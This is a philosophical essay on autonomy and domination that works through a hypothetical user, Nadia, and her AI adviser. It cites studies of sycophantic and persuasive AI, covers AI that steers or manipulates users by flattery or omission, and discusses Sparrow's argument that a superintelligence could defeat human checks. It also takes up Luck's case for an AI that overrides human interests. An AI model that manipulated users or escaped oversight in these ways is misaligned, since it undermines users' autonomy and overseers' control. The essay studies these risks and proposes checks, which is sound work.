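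Other results are milder. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026) compared sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that presented several perspectives. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make the 1,099 people in one study blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a three-week trial, people who used sycophantic AI became slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70) but spent no less time with others. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, whereas those who preferred the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

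A superior adviser whose answers matched its judgment would not tell Nadia that a bad plan was good. But it could still flatter her by omission, answering every question accurately without ever asking why she was so sure about the marsh.

Flattery and steering can also occur together. Nearly all of the conversations that Frantzi and colleagues studied contained flattery or softened disagreement. This behaviour affected how people felt about the conversation but was unrelated to how far their opinions moved. So Nadia can't infer from an adviser's agreeable manner that it isn't steering her opinions.

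### Taking no for an answer

If Nadia can't expect to win arguments with her adviser, she needs to be able to end them. Westlund's 2018 paper *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* helps explain what this involves. Consenting, refusing and promising are normative powers, and Westlund argues that they depend partly on other people recognizing that a person has as much basic authority to use them as anyone else. She draws on feminist work about silencing. For example, a man may take a woman's "no" as coyness rather than a refusal. Philosophers call recognizing it as a refusal "uptake", and Westlund argues that failures of uptake compromise autonomy.

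Suppose Nadia tells the adviser that she has heard the case for music and is staying in the valley. The adviser might treat this as information about which arguments don't work on her, and return next week with a better one. Her refusal would then change only which argument it used. If it instead accepted her refusal as settling the matter, it would stop arguing and help her with the valley as well as it could. It could say once that it still thought she was wrong. It could also reopen the question if something important changed, as when the survey found the river too warm for salmon, but not merely because it had thought of a more persuasive argument.

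This differs from flattery, because the adviser doesn't have to agree with her. It is also compatible with answerability. The farmer can fairly keep asking Nadia about his field after she is tired of the subject, because she owes him an answer. She doesn't owe the adviser one, so she may end their discussion whenever she likes, even when she is losing the argument.

An AI may be unable to give uptake at all. If uptake requires recognizing a person's authority, and the adviser recognizes nothing, then when Nadia says no, it only behaves as though she had refused. That may be enough for practical purposes, since an adviser that reliably stops still protects her decision, much as a lock protects a person's privacy without respecting her. But a refusal is also supposed to change what others are permitted to do, and for that Nadia needs people who accept that she was entitled to refuse.

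### Teachers and pupils

A philosophy teacher can win nearly every argument with a first-year student, yet few people think this threatens the student's autonomy. A good teacher holds back some of her advantage. She raises one objection at a time, gives him time to answer, and may defend his position when he gives it up too easily. Both also expect the gap between them to narrow, so that years later he may tell her she was wrong about Kant and she will owe him a reply.

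Axel Honneth holds that people become free by gaining confidence and self-respect through the recognition of others. McQueen objects that this makes recognition seem like something a person needs only until she has developed properly. He thinks adults still need it, because they continually argue over how to interpret the norms they live by, and they can take part only if others treat them as having a say. The teacher's second job, once the student has grown up, is therefore to treat him as someone whose objections count.

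Nadia may never catch up with her adviser. The nearest evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who coached 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The coaching was short, though, and the debaters were learning to persuade others rather than to hold their own views. In board games, practising against unbeatable programs has made people better players, but they still lose to the programs.

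One justification for a teacher's methods is that a student can eventually judge whether years of correction were good for him, partly because he has learned enough to argue with the teacher. This justification is lost if the adviser always remains far more capable than the person it advises. Nadia might never be able to judge her adviser's best arguments, but she could judge some of the results, such as whether she now notices weak reasons sooner or can state the farmer's case fairly. If she showed no such improvement after eight years, it would be hard to call what the adviser did teaching.

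The gap doesn't remove Nadia's authority, however. Darwall's equality is between people who can make and respond to demands, and it doesn't require them to be equally good at arguing. A barrister's daughter may lose every argument with her mother until she is fifty. Her mother could reasonably choose her school when she was ten, but at thirty the daughter can choose her own career even after losing the argument about it, and her mother has to accept the choice. As with self-trust, the daughter needs only enough competence for the decision. If Nadia's adviser accepted her decisions only once she could out-argue it, it would never accept them.

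## Does dependence on another take autonomy away?

The barrister's daughter can overrule her mother about her career partly because she pays her own rent. If her mother paid it and would stop if she disobeyed, the daughter could have little say in how she lived, even if she trusted her own judgment and could answer for her plans. Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argued that theories based only on a person's psychology leave this out. On her view, a person is autonomous only if certain relations hold between her and the people around her.

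### Power over one's own life

In a later book, Oshana (2006) distinguishes command over one's motives from command over one's life. A conscript might have exactly the desires he thinks he should have and never act against his better judgment, yet lack command over his life because a sergeant decides when he eats and where he sleeps. For Oshana, autonomy is actual power and authority over matters central to a person's life, such as her work, her partner and whether to start a family. Oshana doesn't require control over everything that happens to a person, which nobody has.

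Her chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection says that an autonomous person has the ability to oversee these central matters, the warrant to do so, and the power to act on that ability. Whether she has them depends largely on her circumstances. Across her writings, Oshana's conditions include these:

- The person can reason competently about her life.
- She can pursue values and goals that differ from those of people with power over her, without facing reprisals that would deter her.
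- Nobody can make her take responsibility for other people's needs and expectations against her will.
- She has a wide range of rights and options.
- She has enough money that others can't easily control her through her needs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three of Oshana's cases. A medieval serf lives under the protection of a lord who controls the routine business of the serf's life. A woman Oshana calls "Taliban Woman" may not earn her own living, has no legal custody of her children, has no say in her daughters' schooling, and can travel only with a male relative. If she breaks the rules, she faces swift and harsh punishment. Both the serf and the woman might sincerely endorse their lives, but Oshana denies that either is autonomous. The woman's plan for her life continues only because other people will it. The third case is a newly released prisoner who reasons well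 and wants to go back to prison. Oshana counts him as autonomous for as long as he is out, whatever he wants.

So a person can want a life under someone's control and still be autonomous, but endorsing such a life doesn't make her autonomous. Oshana therefore disagrees with Friedman and Christman, who look at whether a person endorses her life, and with philosophers who say servile aims can't be autonomous.

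Oshana's treatment of Hill's Deferential Wife is harder to reconcile with the prisoner case. She writes that the wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." This makes sense if poverty or the law keeps the wife in the marriage. But suppose nobody threatens her, and she could leave tomorrow and live comfortably. Then only her own willingness keeps her under her husband's direction. She resembles a released prisoner who goes back to his unlocked cell every night and does what the guard tells him. Oshana has to say whether autonomy depends on who *could* direct a person's life or on who actually does. Her discussion of power suggests that someone who could easily take back control still has it, but her remark about the wife suggests that they don't.

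### Needing help and taking direction

Everyone depends on somebody. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher of care, starts from infancy, illness and frail old age, when people can't survive without someone else's labor. She adds that those who look after them often depend on others too, because caring leaves them little time to earn a living. Oshana accepts that people are needy, and borrows Martha Nussbaum's idea that a theory of justice should start with people who are both capable and in need of care. But she thinks the dependence in most adults' lives does no serious harm to their autonomy.

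Jennifer Nedelsky goes further and calls independence an illusion. In Veltman and Piper's collection, Marilyn Friedman replies that dependence comes in many kinds and degrees, so being independent in some respect means depending on others relatively little in that respect. A woman with plenty of her own money is financially independent, even though she relies on a bank to keep it safe and on other people to grow her food. Friedman thinks this modest independence is worth having, especially for people whose needs expose them to someone else's power. She quotes Onora O'Neill on poor women in debt, who can't object much to the price a creditor offers for their crops when they will need another loan to survive.

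O'Neill's example suggests that the problem is less the women's need than what the creditor can do with it. A woman who can't get out of bed without a care assistant could employ him, tell him when to come, and replace him if he is rude. She would need his help every day, but he wouldn't direct her life. Taliban Woman could walk to the market by herself, but she has to wait for a male relative to take her. She needs less help than the disabled woman but is far more subordinate.

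Needing someone's help can still turn into subordination to them. If the care assistant were the only one in the county, he might start deciding when his employer got up. Oshana therefore proposes three questions for telling dangerous dependence from ordinary dependence. What part of the person's life is insecure, and does it matter much? How hard would she have to work to challenge the insecurity? What would she have to give up to do so? Oshana's example is low-paid work, such as cleaning houses or waiting tables. A cleaner who is one paycheck away from losing her home can't easily object to how her employer treats her. Oshana contrasts such workers with tenured professors like herself, who also depend on a salary but have more financial security.

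Friedman also points out that people can, without contradiction, turn the skills they learned in a relationship against the person who taught them. If Nadia learned from her adviser how to spot a weak argument, she could use that skill on the adviser's own arguments, and the criticism would still be her own.

### Could Nadia do without her adviser?

Nadia asks her adviser about nearly everything. Under Oshana's conditions, whether she is autonomous depends partly on what would happen if she stopped. Anyone who equated autonomy with self-sufficiency would worry about the dependence itself.

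In variant A, where she gives her own reasons for the work and has other confidants, she can refuse the adviser's recommendation to teach music and stay in the valley without anyone punishing her. The adviser doesn't provide her money and can't take away her friends. But even mild reprisals can deter someone. If the adviser's answers about the valley became shorter and less careful after each refusal, she might learn to agree with it, perhaps without noticing why. She meets the condition only if the adviser helps her just as well with plans it advised against. She also has no duty to look after the adviser, though she could feel that she did if it sounded hurt whenever she ignored it.

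Nadia could close her account in a minute, and no law or relative would stop her, but Oshana's third question is how much she would lose by leaving. Over eight years the adviser has recorded which willows died, what Nadia promised each farmer, and how she felt about the work in its second winter. Friedman's wealthy woman relies on a bank, but she owns the money and can move it. If Nadia could likewise take her records to another adviser, she would depend on advisers in general without depending on this one. If the company kept the records, leaving would set the restoration back by years, and she might reasonably put up with a lot before she left.

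Carrying on alone is the most demanding of the three. If the adviser went out of service, Nadia would have to hire a hydrologist to replace its flood forecasts, and the hydrologist would be slower, more expensive and less accurate. The restoration might even fail as a result, but Nadia would have lost only help. A pianist can't carry on without a piano either, but she still runs her own life. If Nadia also couldn't decide which field to flood first, or what she would count as success, then the adviser had been supplying direction as well as forecasts. She would still have the warrant to run her life, but she would have lost some of the ability to do it.

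So she needs to be able to find other help and adapt the aim to what she can manage, even if she would do less well without the adviser. That still requires more than a legal right to leave, because a relationship can make someone unable to live outside it even when she is legally free to go.

The same reasoning suggests, surprisingly, that Nadia may be autonomous even in variant B, where she refers every challenge back to the adviser. Westlund would deny this if her deference is deep. But on Oshana's account, she may be like the released prisoner, who wants someone else to run his life but is in a position to run it himself. If she could easily stop deferring tomorrow, she still has power over her life, even though she doesn't use it. This conclusion seems too generous if she never will use that power, and it raises the problem of the Deferential Wife again. It also assumes that she is still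 able to take over, which would be hard to know after eight years in which she hasn't used that ability.

Oshana's questions don't settle whether Nadia is autonomous in the other variants. In D, she would lose her only confidant if she left. In C, she can refuse the advice as easily as in A, but the company can alter it at will. Oshana also requires the absence of domination, and a power can be dominating even if nobody uses it.

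### A theory of autonomy or of a good society?

John Christman objects that Oshana's account is perfectionist, meaning that it builds in a view about which ways of living are better. He thinks it implicitly holds up equality as an ideal and so makes autonomy incompatible with any other social arrangement. A woman might think for years before entering a convent and vowing obedience. On Oshana's account, she still seems not to be autonomous if her superiors control her days and she would lose her home and her friends by leaving.

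Oshana can reply that she doesn't rule out any preference, as the case of the prisoner shows. She also says that autonomy isn't the only good and that a life can have meaning without it. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, concedes that accounts like hers are perfectionist, but only in a "thin" way that should not concern us. This is fair insofar as Oshana asks that people be able to live otherwise, not that they do. But her account isn't completely neutral. For some nuns, the point of the vow is that they can't easily take it back, and Oshana would call that a loss of autonomy even if it is a gain in everything else they care about.

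Diana Meyers raises a different problem. Some people are "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters" who thrive when they have social norms to oppose, so autonomy should be possible even under a very oppressive regime. Philosophers' intuitions about such people differ. Khader (2020) points out in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that some philosophers see a person who suffers racism and joins an antiracist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana sees that person as a central example of how oppression diminishes it.

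Both can be right if one is talking about local autonomy and the other about global autonomy. The resister's decision to resist may be as much her own as any decision could be, which makes her locally autonomous. But other people may still control where she lives and what work she does, so she is not globally autonomous. In Oshana's third question, the struggle itself counts against autonomy. If Nadia had to argue with her adviser every evening to stop it rearranging her week, she might become sharper and enjoy the fight, but she would have less control over her week than someone who didn't have to argue.

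Another worry is that very few people will pass the test. If the cleaner lacks autonomy because she is one paycheck away from losing her home, so do many other workers. Humphries accepts this. He thinks people lack autonomy in ways that may surprise them, and that this is a problem with the world rather than with the theory. His reply works well if autonomy is something people can have more or less of. But the reply would be alarming if autonomy meant the basic status that entitles an adult to make her own decisions, because the cleaner plainly has that status.

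### Interfering for the sake of autonomy

It can seem disrespectful to tell a competent woman who endorses her life that she isn't autonomous. Uma Narayan complains that Western feminists tend to see women elsewhere as either prisoners of patriarchy or its dupes. She describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and standing that the veil signifies.

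Oshana's account is less open to this charge than one that faults the women's reasoning or values, because it locates the problem in their circumstances. A woman can agree that she has few options without feeling insulted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daventry and Stoljar both argue that merely calling someone nonautonomous doesn't disrespect her. Nadia could hear that she would lose too much by leaving her adviser and take this as a criticism of the company's terms. How other people act on such a judgment is a separate question, and it is the focus of Khader's criticism.

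Khader thinks feminists need a concept of autonomy for two purposes, and that accounts which make good social conditions part of autonomy serve both badly. One purpose is to give women an ideal of character that helps them resist oppression. Her example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of color whose colleagues expect her to wear expensive clothes, straighten her hair and always be agreeable. If autonomy means having whatever brings success where she lives, Lydia would have to comply to meet the ideal, and complying reinforces the expectations. If it means living as an equal, she would have to act as though people already treated her as one, and she may lose cases and promotions.

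Oshana could answer that she is describing a condition people live in, not a virtue they should display. Khader would say that Oshana's account then gives Lydia no guidance. That may be acceptable, since a theory of health can describe health without implying that sick people should act as though they were well. Nadia would make a similar mistake if she ignored a flood forecast to prove that she didn't need her adviser, because she would still need it and the village might flood.

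The second job is to limit paternalism, and here Khader's case is stronger. People usually object to coercing a competent adult because it violates her autonomy. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, they lose some of that protection while their oppressors keep it. Coercion might even seem to increase their autonomy if it gives them new options. Clare Chambers, for example, supports a ban on breast implants, which might free women from the expectation that they have large breasts. Anyone who counts options as autonomy may also see only the gain from such measures and overlook the loss. If Lydia has come to enjoy dressing up for work, a rule against it takes away something she cares about.

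An article in The Philosopher describes this kind of harm in some development programs that tried to stop girls from leaving school early without asking the girls and women what they thought. The programs overlooked violence at the schools, or the fact that marriage promised more economic security than an education did. Denying small loans to girls who left school then made their lives harder.

Oshana replies that oppression diminishes people's autonomy and a theory only describes this. Khader answers that philosophers have some choice about which concept of autonomy to adopt and should consider how people will use it. She would say that oppressed people lack opportunities, which is bad enough, and keep the word "autonomy" for governing oneself. Khader is criticizing a position Oshana has taken, since Oshana has written that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed to protect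 a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct.

Humphries argues that accounts like Oshana's are not paternalist and necessarily oppose the power relations that paternalism requires. An official who may overrule a woman's decisions for her own good has the sort of power over her that the lord had over the serf. This is a good argument against giving anyone a guardian, but it is weaker against a single law, such as a ban on implants, that removes one choice and then leaves people alone.

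A simpler defense is to separate the autonomy that protects people from coercion, which nearly every adult has, from the fuller control over one's life that Oshana describes. Khader finds such divisions ad hoc, but philosophers distinguish basic from ideal autonomy for reasons unrelated to defending Oshana's view. The distinction is useful in the case of the Taliban Woman, who has very little control over her life but is still entitled to refuse a rescue she doesn't want.

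Suppose the village council decided that Nadia depended too much on her adviser and limited her to an hour with it each week. She might get more practice at judging for herself, but she would lose help with an aim she cares about, and the council would be directing her life in a way the adviser never had. If the danger is that she would lose too much by leaving the adviser, the council could instead require the company to give her a usable copy of her records. Khader points out that some opportunities are hard to secure without coercion. Here the council would be coercing the company, and Nadia would be free to keep her adviser or leave it.

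## Is a person free under a kind adviser with unchecked power?

Suppose the council gets its way and the company gives Nadia a usable copy of her records. The people who run the company wish her well and have never interfered with the advice she gets, but in variant C they could still change it at any time without asking her. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, think this power takes away some of her freedom even if the company never uses it, though it isn't obvious that she has lost anything in that case.

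### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be free. But he does as he likes only because she lets him, and he would have to stop if she changed her mind. The Romans called this relationship *dominatio*, however kind the master was.

Pettit (2024) has done more than any other philosopher to revive the republican idea of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he starts from Isaiah Berlin's image of options as doors. A choice is free only if all its doors are open, including those the person doesn't want to go through. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will. He reasons that if a prisoner can't become free by changing what he wants, a slave shouldn't be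 able to become free by keeping his master's goodwill.

Some philosophers doubt the example. Goldwater argues that supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do contain interference. For instance, a law requiring the return of runaways arguably already interferes with the slave, whatever his master does. But nobody in variant C has yet interfered with Nadia, so if she is less free there, the company's power alone must explain it.

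*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination to AI. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices that the other can make. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can interfere at will and the other person doesn't control whether it does. Interference on a person's own terms is therefore not domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) gives the example of a man who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key at midnight and wants it immediately, the friend who refuses is following the man's own instructions. Nadia, who is always miserable in February, could likewise tell her adviser never to discuss giving up the valley during that month.

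Pettit also thinks power stops being arbitrary if the people under it can effectively contest its use when that use doesn't reflect their interests or ideas. A successful complaint has to change what happens, so a complaints box isn't enough.

Pettit proposes the eyeball test for judging whether people have enough protection. They pass if they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so a timid person can pass it and a defiant one can fail. By this test, an adviser's superior judgment is not domination in itself. Nadia can defer to an adviser that is usually right and still pass, because she would have the same reason to defer if the adviser had no power over her.

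### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, have since looked for ways to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that we would be unfree even if they succeeded:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will.
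2. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Sparrow takes this step from the people who worry about such AI.
3. So the only thing that would stop a friendly superintelligence from harming us is that it didn't want to.
4. Its goodwill would not make us free, just as the master's goodwill does not free the slave.
5. So we would be unfree under it, however well it treated us.

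Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly superintelligence, even if it asked what they wanted and did it. He holds that a government has to listen to its citizens, but that they must also be able to overthrow it if it fails to convince them, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. We would be unfree even if the AI never wanted to harm us, because it still could if it wanted to. Sparrow concedes that people would keep their freedom if its design made it *unable* to want to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could build such a thing, or that it would be a genuine agent, and he fears that its fixed idea of our interests might be wrong. He thinks we should reconsider researching AI at all if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence.

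Sparrow thus rejects the assumption that an AI's good intentions would be enough.

### A perfectly good God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument with three premises:

- We should want to be free.
- If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
- If we should not want anything to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

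Luck then replaces the AI with a God who can do anything, knows everything and always does what is best. Sparrow's reasons seem to apply equally well to God. God is benevolent, but a dictator can be too. God might consult us, but we could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as equals. God's inability to want evil doesn't obviously distinguish God from the AI, since most people can't form a desire to torture a child for fun and are still agents. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that there is no God. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does.

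Luck grants that God and the AI would both dominate us. He rejects the first premise, that we should want to be free, in favor of a weaker one, that we should want to be free but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. In support, he imagines a future in which people create powerful new technologies with the help of a friendly AI that can't act against our interests. Despite the AI's efforts, these technologies lead humanity into extreme decadence. People grow afraid of losing their luxuries and destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In a second future, the AI can act against our interests and stops them. Luck considers this future better, even though people are less free in it. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children can have adequate care and intimacy only if their parents have some unchecked power over them.

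The story of the attack shows that it can be good for someone to have the power to stop us from wronging others. But the story does little to justify power over Nadia's choice between the valley and music, since neither option has to wrong anyone. A police force can also prevent wrongs under laws that people can contest, although this wouldn't help in Luck's story, where humanity as a whole has gone bad. As for parents, Luck himself says that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not.

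The comparison with God is also less reassuring when a company controls the adviser. The kind people who run Nadia's company could sell it next year to owners who give the adviser new instructions, while a perfectly good God can't be bought or instructed. Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

### Power over what a person comes to want

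The superintelligence Sparrow describes could force people to do things, whereas an adviser only talks to them. If advice is never interference, Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to a power to give advice, however influential the advice is.

Honest advice doesn't seem to be interference. Pettit says an offer a person can refuse gives her a new option and leaves the old ones as they were, and telling Nadia that the local school needs a music teacher does much the same. But in *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts deceiving people about their options, or manipulating how they understand them, as interference, along with force and threats. An adviser that can mislead Nadia at will therefore has the kind of power his definition describes, even if it has always been honest. The choices at stake also matter, because Pettit includes changing one's occupation among the basic liberties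 a free person needs.

This argument applies less strongly to friends. Any friend could also lie to Nadia, but would risk being caught and might lose her friendship and other people's respect. Pettit accepts that such social pressure can sometimes keep power in check without any law. It is a weaker check on a superior adviser, which has far more knowledge than Nadia about most subjects and eight years of evidence about what moves her. In the experiment on opinions about feminism, the same model could move people in either direction.

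Someone would have power over how a person's aims form if they could influence, at will and outside her control, which lives she considers, how she understands them, or what standards she judges them by. An adviser might leave out music, describe the valley in words that had stirred Nadia before, or teach her that worthwhile projects outlast the people who begin them. An honest adviser might do any of these things too, since nobody can mention every possible life. They become means of domination if someone can use them for any purpose they like and Nadia cannot stop it.

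In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) makes a similar claim about advertising and social media algorithms, which he says have the power to mold thoughts and perceptions as well as behavior. He imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. The man knows what he is guarding against, much as a slave knows not to annoy his master.

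Nadia may not know that she is under someone's power. If someone can change what she wants, they can leave all her options open and she will still choose the one they prefer. She would have no reason to flatter or fear anyone. Pettit allows for this, because he thinks a person can discover only afterwards that she was under someone's power. *DeliberationBench (2026)* describes a related worry that language models could undermine people's autonomy by deceiving them or bypassing their rational capacities.

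### Ignoring the adviser or leaving it

Nadia can ignore any recommendation, which protects her from advice she can see is bad. But if the adviser describes teaching music and leaves out the part she would have loved, being able to ignore the advice doesn't help, because she doesn't know that anything is missing.

Being able to leave is better protection. A slave who could leave without losing anything would hardly be a slave, and if Nadia meets Oshana's conditions, the company can't keep her by making it too hard to go. The risk of losing customers also gives the company a reason to behave well, but only if customers are likely to notice when something is wrong. Leaving wouldn't change the aims Nadia already has. She would still love the valley and judge her next adviser partly by standards she learned from the last one. Being able to leave therefore removes most of the company's power to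 coerce her, but much less of its power to shape what she wants.

### The adviser's power and the company's

In variant C, the company could have the adviser recommend projects on land the company hopes to sell. The adviser might also steer Nadia without anyone at the company wanting it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* warns that AI systems may learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. In variant A, the company can't change the advice at will, but the adviser itself might still have the power to steer her.

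Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will. They add that an algorithm can transmit its creators' will, so if a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions. Pettit defines agency more broadly, counting a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them. A superior adviser might well qualify. If it doesn't, an adviser that misleads Nadia without the company's direction is more like a faulty compass than a master, but the company could still dominate her through it.

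Pettit thinks the law should protect people from domination by prohibiting harmful conduct and by helping them defend themselves, for example through consumer rights and class actions. In Nadia's case, this suggests different checks for each power.

| Power | Possible legal checks | Possible technical checks |
|---|---|---|
| The company can change the advice | A duty to announce changes and put users' interests first; a right to sue together with other users; an independent inspector | A version that the company can't alter without Nadia's consent; a public log of its instructions; comparisons of old and new answers to the same questions |
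| The adviser can steer Nadia by itself | Liability for the company if it ignores signs of steering; a right to an outside review of her conversations | Tests of whether irrelevant details change its advice; a separate system that looks for omissions; a reliable way to correct it or switch it off |

The right to sue together matters because Nadia could almost never prove on her own that the company had slanted her advice. Ten thousand users would have a stronger case if they had all become passionate about the same company's land.

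These checks make power contestable only if someone can act on what they reveal. Hamilton points out that technology companies operate across borders and innovate faster than governments can regulate them. Contesting the adviser's own power is harder still. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will (2025)* argues that language models lack the moral responsibility that accountability requires. If so, any legal check on the adviser has to apply to the people who run it.

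The checks can also conflict. Locking the adviser so that nobody could ever change it would be the surest way to end the company's power over the advice, but then nobody could correct the adviser if it began to steer Nadia. If the company keeps an unrestricted ability to correct it, the case is variant C again.

A better arrangement would resemble the one with the alcohol cabinet. The company could change the adviser only on terms that Nadia, or an inspector answerable to her and other users, controlled. It might have to give notice and reasons, and get the inspector's agreement. This fits Capasso's view of digital nudges. Capasso holds that freedom online is compatible with some manipulation, but requires that the manipulation not be under alien control and that people have democratic protection against such control.

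A superintelligence of the kind Sparrow imagines could defeat all of these checks. But a superior adviser need not be that powerful. It could predict better than Nadia what will make her happy, and an engineer could still switch it off. Sparrow's argument therefore applies to an adviser only to the extent that nobody can check its power.

### Is domination the right complaint?

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, thinks talk of domination mixes a concern with protection from invasion and a concern with inferiority, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he also objected that republicans worry about mere possibilities. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, illustrates the objection with Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, who could overpower a whole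 community but has no wish to, and goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say he dominates the community, but on Kolodny's account nobody there is his inferior.

Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, so Nadia can't be her adviser's inferior, even if its judgment is much better than hers. She could be inferior to the people who run the company. But Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable when it is limited in scope and easy to escape, so he might see little wrong if she could easily leave. On Pettit's reading of him, the problem could disappear if the people running the company neither used their power nor welcomed having it.

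Pettit thinks this makes too much depend on goodwill. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and culture of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to have complete goodwill toward Nora and perhaps regret his power. Pettit thinks Nora needs a law that takes the power away. By the same reasoning, good managers would not be enough for Nadia.

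Pettit answers the charge about possibilities by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent might appear. In variant C, it is possible for the company to change Nadia's advice today. In variant A, it is possible that the company might someday gain this power, perhaps by persuading her to sign a new contract. That is only a risk, and how much it matters depends on how probable it is. Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power in order to dominate. If everyone at the company had forgotten a setting that controlled Nadia's advice, she would be at risk but not yet under the company's power.

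The distinction answers Kolodny's objection, but it doesn't show how much an unused power matters. Suppose one company can't alter Nadia's advice, and another can but certainly won't. If she cares only about the risk, she has no reason to prefer the first. Yet an adult whose parents kept a legal right to run her affairs would probably want it abolished, even if she were sure they would never use it. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* builds risk into the republican idea of freedom, so that people are unfree if they are subject to a risk of arbitrary interference. On this version, Nadia might become freer if the company became more trustworthy, though Pettit would say the company still had power over her.

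### Could other people always combine?

Simpson argues that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. Any two of them could overpower the slave together, but none could alone. Simpson sees no reason why the goodwill of three masters should make a slave free if the goodwill of one doesn't.

His more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who takes water from a village well. Within living memory, people in some places lynched Dalits for this. In his example, everyone in the village has come to reject the caste system. The man pumps water without hesitation, but only the villagers' consciences keep them from attacking him together. If this is domination, everyone who lives among other people suffers it, and the police can't end it because they could combine against a person too. Republicans can't easily deny that unorganized people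 have such power, since they rely on citizens' joint power to resist the government.

Pettit replies that people need more than numbers to have joint power. Racist customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would support him in telling the newcomer to get out. Without that knowledge, a dominating group might form but does not yet exist. Citizens can jointly check a government because elections and courts give them ready-made plans for doing so, but they have no such plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, drivers follow the rules of the road together without having a joint plan to attack cyclists.

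This reply is more convincing about the village than about revolution, which Simpson treats as the people's ultimate means of control. Revolutions seldom follow a ready-made plan. Pettit says that people do not already have the power to change a constitution by going outside it, though they might come to have it. Citizens may then have a weaker final check on their government than republicans have hoped.

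If Simpson is right, Nadia is unfree in all four variants, since the villagers could always band together to drive her out of the valley. But domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Pettit thinks it depends partly on how difficult and dangerous interference would be. The villagers would have to agree on a plan, act openly and risk prison, whereas the company could change Nadia's advice in an afternoon and she might never find out.

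Icardi draws on Dorothea Gädeke's distinction between opportunistic and robust power. A mugger who catches someone alone in a park may lose his power as soon as a passer-by appears, while a sexist society gives men lasting power over women. The company's power is closer to the robust kind because it lasts as long as the company runs the adviser. So even if complete freedom from domination is impossible, Nadia is less free in C than in A.

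It doesn't follow that her aim is any less her own. If the company has never used its power, she came to love the valley in C just as she did in A. On any account where local autonomy depends only on how an aim was formed, her aim is then equally autonomous in both cases. The company's power does reduce her global autonomy, because whether she continues to govern her life is now partly up to the company. It also gives her less reason to be confident about how she came to love the valley, since she couldn't have told altered advice from any other advice.

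## Does it matter whether the AI is the only adviser?

If the company in variant C changed Nadia's advice, her friends might notice before she did. A friend of twenty years could remark that she had lately become very keen on land she used to find dull. In variant D she has no such friend. She talks to the volunteers about willows but never about whether she is happy, and the adviser is her only confidant.

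### What other people contribute

The usual starting point is Jennifer Nedelsky's claim that relationships, not isolation, enable people to be autonomous. Annette Baier had a similar thought when she called people "second persons", heirs to the others who formed and cared for them. Their idea explains why a child whom nobody raised could hardly govern herself, but it doesn't show that an adult needs several confidants at once. Nadia had parents and teachers long before she had an adviser, and even in D she has one close relationship, if talking to an AI counts as one.

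Marilyn Friedman offers a better argument for having several advisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks relationships can weaken a person's capacity to reflect or strengthen it, for instance by providing role models and self-confidence. She also thinks autonomy can be disruptive, because someone who starts to question the commitments she shares with her family may end up leaving the family, often with the help of new ties. A woman from a strict religious home might first doubt its rules about marriage when she shares a flat with someone who ignores them, even if the flatmate is no wiser than her family.

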